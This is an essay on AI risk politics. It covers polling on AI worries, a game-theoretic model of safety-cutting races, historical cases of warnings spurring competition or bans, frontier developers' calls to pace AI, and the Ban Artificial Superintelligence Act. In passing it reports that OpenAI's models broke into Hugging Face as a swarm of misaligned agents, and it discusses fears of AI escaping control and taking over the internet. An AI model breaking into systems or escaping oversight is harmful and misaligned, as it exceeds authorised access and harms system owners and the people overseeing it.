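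In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named the cost of living. Gallup may have counted some people who feared losing their jobs to AI under unemployment, but that category also got 1%. Even if all of those answers were about AI, the total for AI would be about 2%.

The question makes people name a single problem, though, so they leave out many things they care about. Climate change and the environment also got 1% in September, as did crime and education. Only 3% named healthcare, yet *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that it was among voters' top priorities in October, along with the economy and the war with Iran.

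Far more people say AI worries them when a pollster mentions it than bring it up themselves. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults around the beginning of October. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, about the same share as for people being unable to find work (48%), but well below the shares for gas and energy prices (74%), food and consumer goods (73%) and housing (66%). AI is therefore a common worry that very few people would mention first, so a legislator who ignored it would annoy many voters but might lose few votes.

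### Concern without campaigners

It is hard to tell how much of this worry campaigners caused. There is no good baseline from before they began, because pollsters asked most of their questions about extinction only after ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 had put the subject in the news. A 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, cited by Wilson, found that 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried about it little or not at all. Many people had evidently accepted a large part of the argument without becoming alarmed, and they are unlikely to have all got it from MIRI. Films may be another source; a Minnesota truck driver brought up *The Terminator* when the Associated Press asked about AI in 2026.

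The timing of the change in opinion suggests that campaigners were not its main cause. Warnings about extinction were most prominent in 2023, but attitudes to AI then improved for two years before they worsened. Semafor links the recent change to the arrival of AI in businesses and classrooms. Quinnipiac found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened. They did not feel better informed. In a separate set of trends from Quinnipiac University (2026), 47% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025, and 45% said so in March 2026.

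People often worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. The share of U.S. workers who fear that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points over the past year, to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly oppose it (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

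Internet searches follow a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but remained rare. An international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search figures are a rough guide to what people care about, but this news story seems to have raised interest in regulation more than any campaign had.

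Campaigners can more plausibly claim some credit for the belief that AI might escape human control, because they spent years explaining it when few others did. But when AP-NORC asked about it in September 2026, OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, and the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace. One poll cannot separate the effects of the campaign from the effects of this news.

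The number of people campaigners can reach also limits their influence. Suppose a talk raised its audience's estimate of the risk by an average of six percentage points, as Soares's did, and the effect lasted. One in six American adults would still have to attend such a talk to raise the national average by one point.

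## Whether awareness has set off races

Critics of early outreach fear that warnings about AI attract competitors, and that the fear of losing then makes every developer less careful. A mathematical model from 2013 shows how the fear of losing could have that effect. Whether warnings attract competitors is a historical question, and the best-known cases range from the atomic bomb to the American government's recent interest in AGI.

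### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

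A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is small, teams have similar capabilities and a careless team can easily overtake a careful one.

The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They might get there in stages, each reducing its precautions a little because the others have reduced theirs.

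Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with the same level of safety, *s*. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. An extra win is worth *s* to that team, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss whenever *s* is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5.

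The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were fully careful. Both would gain by agreeing to take every precaution, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. For any number of teams without information, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Information makes this example more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. The winner's capability is two-thirds on average, so its safety is one-third and the chance of disaster is 67%. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can set its safety no higher than its lead over the second team if it wants to stay ahead. For example, a leader at 0.8 would set its safety at 0.3 if the second team were at 0.5. The average lead is one-third, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

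The same formulas give these results for other numbers:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a greater role for skill. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ (the importance of skill) at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

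### What outreach could change

In this model, which does not include the public, "information" means what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues called their result an information hazard, but it is not a reason to keep voters from hearing about the risk of extinction. It is more relevant to Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish the scores of their best internal systems. Publishing scores could make the leader less careful when rivals are hostile and skill matters, as in the last row of the table, but more careful when there is less enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

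The model has a fixed number of teams, none of which can decide to stay out, and no government that could stop them. Outreach might add teams by persuading people that AI is worth building. It might lower enmity if scientists in rival countries came to see a common danger and planned joint projects. But a campaign that focused on what a hostile government would do with powerful AI would raise enmity. The model doesn't cover enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

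Outreach could also change how dangerous people think AI is. In the model, every team knows exactly how much risk it takes by skimping on safety. Suppose instead that both teams in the first example believe that taking no precautions would cause a disaster 75% of the time, when in fact it always would. The same calculation then gives a safety level of about 0.17, and the real chance of disaster rises from 50% to 83%. Correcting the teams' mistake would only bring the chance back down to 50%, because even teams that understand the danger perfectly will race if they dislike each other enough.

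### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for experiments.

American research stayed small for two years, then grew into the Manhattan Project after a British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical. The British work had started from calculations by two refugee physicists in Birmingham, independently of Einstein's letter. Without the letter, the United States would probably still have built the bomb, though perhaps some months later.

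The letter did not provoke Germany either, since German scientists had begun their own uranium project that April. In 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb, but the Americans found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944. By then the American project was close to success, and almost everyone kept working on it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left. So fear of a rival helped sustain the American project for more than two years after Germany had largely stopped competing.

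Einstein and Szilard informed President Roosevelt in private. There was no public campaign, and later secrecy did not stop other countries from pursuing a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

### The founding of OpenAI

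In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He and Musk announced OpenAI that December, along with several researchers and other backers.

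Both men had read the warnings. In 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Altman recommended the same book on his blog, where he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Unlike the half-persuaded friend in Karnofsky's story, Altman knew about the danger and decided to compete anyway.

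*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from before ChatGPT, notes that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. It speculates that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful team that would have no need to hurry. It says OpenAI's creation "probably started a race" with DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, and most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in one early round came from people convinced by its promises about safety.

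In the model's terms, OpenAI added a team, and Altman's email showed some enmity towards Google. It is harder to say what would have happened without OpenAI. Google and DeepMind would have continued their research, and Google's engineers invented the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses. But Google was in little hurry to release a chatbot until ChatGPT came out. Of the four cases, OpenAI is the best evidence that warnings about AI can create a competitor, because its founders recorded their reasons at the time.

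### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Go comes from China, and a huge Chinese audience followed the match. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top Chinese player, at an event in China that the authorities barred broadcasters from showing live. Two months later China's State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

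Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. Still, the government had already included AI in its "Internet Plus" industrial policy in 2015, and the White House published an AI research strategy in October 2016. China would probably have adopted some AI plan without AlphaGo, but the plan might have come later or been less ambitious.

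DeepMind was showing what its program could do, not warning anyone, so this case is better evidence of the effect of impressive products than of awareness campaigns. A national plan is also not the same as a race. The Chinese plan also called for laws, ethical standards and safety assessments, and a government can spend heavily on AI without cutting back on any of them.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

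Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that American laboratories were doing far too little to keep their secrets from China. He expected the American government to take charge of building superintelligence, much as it had done with the atomic bomb. He wanted the United States and its allies to stay well ahead to have time to make the technology safe.

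That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, and in the executive order he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

The order of events suggests, but does not establish, that Aschenbrenner had some influence. The commission's job is to look for threats from China, and the United States had been restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Officials may have taken a vocabulary and a deadline from his essays more than a motive. The Genesis Mission also differs from what the commission asked for, because it aims to speed up science rather than to build AGI before China does.

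Aschenbrenner's wish for a large lead makes some sense in the model. When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so doubling the lead doubles its safety. But the model takes capabilities as given. In practice, a country that tries to widen its lead may frighten its rival into trying harder, and a government that calls the contest a fight for survival raises enmity on both sides.

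Anyone could read Aschenbrenner's essays online, but his proposals were for people who ran AI laboratories or governments. He believed that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the laboratories, understood what was coming.

### The public or the powerful

In all four cases, the people who made the important decisions already had power or money, and none was responding to a campaign aimed at ordinary people. AlphaGo reached a mass audience, but the plan came from the State Council. The cases are therefore weak evidence about mass outreach. They are a better argument against expert persuasion, because private warnings to presidents, investors and security officials seem to have encouraged people to build things.

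The two kinds of outreach overlap. Bostrom wrote mainly for scholars, but his book was on sale, so Musk and Altman could read it. Informing the public inevitably informs ambitious people too, but a wide audience at least includes people who might object. The Manhattan Project had few critics outside its own staff because hardly anyone else knew about it.

These cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because somebody then built something or announced a plan. An investor who read *Superintelligence* and decided to stay away from AI would be much harder to find. To estimate how often warnings lead people to compete, a historian would need to know how many people heard a warning and did nothing, or became more cautious.

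### Developers who asked to slow down

In the summer of 2026, some of the best-informed people became more cautious, at least in what they said. In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 29 July it had 1,171 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

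The two teams in the model face the same problem. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested that coordination might let teams agree to leave a dangerous equilibrium, and the signatories wanted someone to create a way to do that.

Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta AI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode, the youth group that Leicht holds up as a model, helped the organisers. But some signatories had reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

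The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter's wording because people could support preparing a way to slow down without agreeing that the time had come to use it. OpenAI employee Shantanu Jain explained in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* why such preparation might be necessary: by default, companies and countries benefit from going as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off with a slower transition.

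OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels".

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees, who had asked for the option of slowing down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

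He proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law might stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, provided that each side could check the other's compliance.

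Evaluators matter because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to be careful if they cannot check it. In the two-team example, even after both teams had agreed to take every precaution, each would gain by secretly taking fewer.

Even so, Amodei kept competing with China. He wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believes American companies can slow down only because they are ahead.

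### How rivals and governments replied

Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would slow releases while the companies kept racing in private.

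Others suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and limits that the leading companies negotiated among themselves might protect them from newcomers. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) quotes Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, who supported independent evaluation but objected that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective". Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks called the pacing campaign a "ninja move". The investment analyst Gene Munster expected the companies to slow only slightly, which he compared to going from 200 miles an hour to 195.

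President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax" and said the argument for slowing down played into the hands of his opponents and China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, told him over the phone that they would not let that happen. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also said "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

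A warning from an American developer met with suspicion in China, partly because its author, Amodei, also wanted to keep chips from China. It also led Trump to restate the case for winning the AI race, but he had long said similar things, so it probably did not make him keener to compete. Within weeks, his government had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had published an accord with AI companies that recommended steps similar to the first one Amodei proposed.

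Anthropic's later actions are mixed evidence. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. AI tools that do part of the research could produce such a speed-up without anyone deciding to hurry, but faster development is still the opposite of what Amodei had called for. At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the release of its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, although many in the AI safety community were criticising it.

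The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence against the model's assumption that safety only ever holds a team back. Share prices move for many reasons, and in September several large AI companies had lost 4% to 8% of their value after Amodei's essay. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives other grounds for thinking that caution can help a company compete. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, public awareness could make a race safer, because more people would reward careful developers.

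That pressure might not work on every developer. Astral Codex Ten warned that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly affect those susceptible to shame, and that slowing them down would give the lead to companies or countries that cared less. The replies in 2026 partly fit this prediction. The companies that welcomed the employees' letter had talked about safety since their founding, while Meta said nothing about the letter. But staff at Meta and Google also signed it, so concern was not limited to companies with a reputation for caution.

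Amodei also admits that his strategy has a drawback. A company influences its competitors most when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The calls to slow down are weak evidence about whether public campaigns reduce racing, because Amodei and the employees learned about the danger mainly from their own work and the summer's accidents. Their example weakens the claim that knowing about AI's power always makes people hurry, but their understanding was far deeper than any public campaign could provide.

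### Slower, but ahead of China

Ordinary Americans seem to hold much the same mix of views as Amodei. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, within a week of his essay. Most respondents worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Respondents generally preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. More wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, yet most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

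These wishes are compatible if America's lead is large enough that it can slow down without losing it, or if China slows down too. Otherwise people would have to choose, and their answers don't show which they would give up. The AP-NORC poll from the same month offers a hint, since far more people thought it highly important to keep AI under human control than to compete with China. For now, politicians who want to slow down and those who want to win can both claim majority support.

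Fear of AI does not necessarily make people want their armed forces to use less of it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated their agreement with four statements about the risks of AI, covering unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

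Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk to be less supportive of military AI, but they were slightly more supportive. Among people with similar views on other matters, each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, compared with 0.45 for perceived benefit and 0.17 for hawkishness.

One possible explanation is a security dilemma, in which people fear AI because it is powerful and so want their own side to have it. This is close to what critics of outreach predict. But Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that people who see large risks may simply think AI is important, and their survey results are consistent with both explanations. A third possibility is that some respondents tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise their scores for risks, benefits and support together.

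Other results from the survey do not fit the security dilemma well. People with little faith in international rules supported military AI less, when they should have supported it more if fear of rivals were the main reason for support. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, but distrust of China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States.

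## Whether awareness has led to premature bans

Critics of early outreach expect frightened voters and legislators to ban things before anyone knows which rules would help. Testing this against history requires a way of telling a premature ban from one that was merely strict. Four questions help:

1. What did people know about the danger when the ban began?
2. Did the ban cover the dangerous activity and little else?
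3. What did it cost, including benefits that people went without?
4. How easily could officials change or end it once they knew more?

Whether a ban was premature depends on both its length and the evidence for it. A six-month halt needs little evidence, because a mistaken one does little harm and soon ends, while a permanent prohibition needs much more. A ban on something that later proved harmless may still have been sensible given what people knew at the time.

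Genetic engineering provides three cases. In each, early openness might have caused the ban or made it milder.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on the kinds of gene-splicing that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

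The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California with journalists watching. They agreed to let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions for those estimated to be riskier, and to continue the pause on the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into official guidelines in June 1976.

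That summer Harvard University was planning a laboratory for work at the second-highest level of containment. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held crowded public hearings, and in July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on work at the top two levels. It also appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer, to study the matter. The council extended the moratorium while the board worked. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards, and in February the council passed an ordinance doing so.

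The moratorium does well on the test. Nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, but the ban covered only the riskier ones, lasted seven months and was designed to expire. It did not drive biotechnology companies away. Biogen, one of the first, set up laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became a world centre of the industry.

The scientists' own rules probably hindered research more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the gene for human insulin had to work at a British military laboratory because the guidelines required the highest level of containment. A rival group in California used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and succeeded first. As years passed without an accident, the National Institutes of Health relaxed most of its restrictions.

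Early openness helped cause the ban, since the hearings would have been unlikely if biologists had never said in print that their work might be dangerous. It probably also softened the ban, because the guidelines had already sorted experiments by risk, which let the council restrict some and leave the rest alone. The residents who spent months learning about the research ended up permitting it. However, people who serve on a board for months come to understand far more than anyone would from a mass campaign.

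### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments restricted genetically modified (GM) crops for much longer. The European Union approved several in the 1990s, but after October 1998 it approved no more for over five years, although no law required it to stop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the European Commission ended the freeze by approving a variety of sweetcorn for import.

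The European halt was harder to justify than the one in Cambridge. Questions about herbicide-resistant weeds and harm to insects were reasonable, but there was little sign that the approved foods made people ill, and in 2016 a large review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that they did. The freeze applied to every new GM crop, regardless of how it had been modified. It also did harm far from Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage, partly because its government feared losing exports to Europe.

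The freeze was also hard to undo in practice. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a case against it at the World Trade Organization in 2006, after it had formally ended. Since 2015 EU governments have been able to opt out of growing EU-approved GM crops, and more than half did so that year. The only GM crop European farmers grow commercially is a type of maize the EU approved in 1998.

Early openness is hard to blame for this. In February 1996 British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes, which was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. That March the government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after saying it was no danger to them. In the autumn American GM soya began arriving mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. Campaigners and newspapers could then easily portray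 companies and officials as having acted without asking the public.

Denmark and the United States do not fully fit this account. Denmark passed a law on gene technology in 1986 and held a citizens' conference on the subject the next year, yet its government was among the five that blocked approvals, so early discussion does not reliably make people tolerant. Most Americans ate GM food for years without knowing it, and American regulators kept approving new crops. This suggests that some technologies spread more easily when the public pays no attention, as critics of outreach would predict.

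### Gene drives

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that nearly all the offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Scientists hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria.

At the international level, early openness about gene drives led to calls for a ban and then to a more moderate rule. In July 2014 Kevin Esvelt, then a biologist at Harvard, and his colleagues described how to build gene drives with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They published before anyone had built one so that the public and regulators could discuss the idea first. Two years later more than 160 campaign groups asked the governments in the UN biodiversity convention for a moratorium. The governments declined, and in 2018 asked for case-by-case assessment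 and, where appropriate, the consent of affected communities.

The outcome was worse in Burkina Faso. Target Malaria, a research project led from Imperial College London, had worked with a Burkinabè institute since 2012, and its staff spent much of that time explaining the work to villagers and asking for their agreement. In 2019 it released sterile genetically modified mosquitoes in one village. On 11 August 2025 it released another strain, designed to produce mostly male offspring, in a second village. Neither strain carried a gene drive. Within two weeks the military government had stopped all of the project's work and ordered staff to destroy its samples. Target Malaria said the country's regulators had approved the release.

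This looks like the clearest premature ban of the three. The released mosquitoes would have died out on their own, and the government stopped even the laboratory research that could have shown how risky a gene drive would be. Malaria kills thousands of people in Burkina Faso every year, most of them small children, so delaying a possible remedy could lead to many more deaths. Another government could reverse the order, but it would have to rebuild the mosquito colonies and rehire the staff.

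Target Malaria's openness gave local opponents something to campaign against, and false claims about the mosquitoes spread online. But the military government was already suspicious of foreign-funded organisations, and the project's main funder was the Gates Foundation. The project had won over the people who lived near the mosquitoes, but their agreement had little influence on the government. If scientists had released the mosquitoes secretly and someone had found out, the reaction would probably have been worse.

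### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

No country has yet banned advanced AI. The most serious attempt in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

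The first definition depends heavily on whether a system has to beat an average adult, which would be a low bar for the AI of 2026, or the best specialist in every field, which would be a very high one. An earlier version was even looser. In a summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, included systems that only "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have covered products already on sale.

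The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. These characteristics are tied to specific dangers far more closely than a comparison with human intelligence is. But chatbots can already deceive people, so regulators would have to decide how much deception would trigger the ban.

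The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it generally defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or deploy any not yet released. Under that wording, a company could not retrain a released model to remove a newly discovered flaw.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Because there is no fixed end date, a slow or hostile administration could prolong the pause for years, perhaps without meaning to. Afterwards a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI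 in the US* adds that the department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people with no connection to a company. Some other offenders would face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the government to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

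Warnings about AI clearly helped to produce this bill. Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, and he asked in an interview whether anyone wanted an intelligence that could act "independently of human control". News also helped. The sponsors wrote in their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), that "nearly every day, there is a frightening new story" about the technology companies.

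People who take the danger seriously disagree about the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. One of them, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

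Both bills were still in committee after the midterm elections of 3 November. The Democrats won control of the House and the Senate, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could veto either bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His administration has already issued an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing of new models.

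### A threshold from 2023

Leicht said in 2025 that a demand to limit training to about 10²⁵ operations had become basically unworkable. The bill used the same number a year later.

The facts mostly support him. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice the threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. So the threshold no longer singles out a few experimental systems, and an immediate pause would stop work on many products that businesses use every day. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill that would set up a testing programme, used a threshold ten times as high, even though testing a model is a much milder requirement than halting work on it.

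The threshold also misses some capable models. By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is about six times a model's active parameters (the learned numbers it uses for each token, a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens in its training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the threshold, yet the model did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, which doesn't add to the count of training operations.

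The bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. This answers Leicht's complaint that campaigners get stuck with an old number, since a regulator could change the threshold without a new law. But the president would first have to nominate a department head and the Senate would have to approve them, and the old threshold would apply until then. The ban on precursor characteristics partly makes up for this, because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of how much computing went into it.

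Casar also says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. Some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied to them that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a fair defence of regulation in general, but it gives no reason to start the pause at 10²⁵ operations instead of, say, 10²⁷. The higher threshold would affect far fewer companies and do much less harm if the sponsors turned out to be wrong.

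### Data centres on the ballot

While Congress did nothing, American towns were restricting AI data centers. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 33 of 45 local measures had passed by the morning after the November elections, another six were on course to pass, and five places had not reported. Reports from that morning often gave only the first figure, which makes the result look closer than it was.

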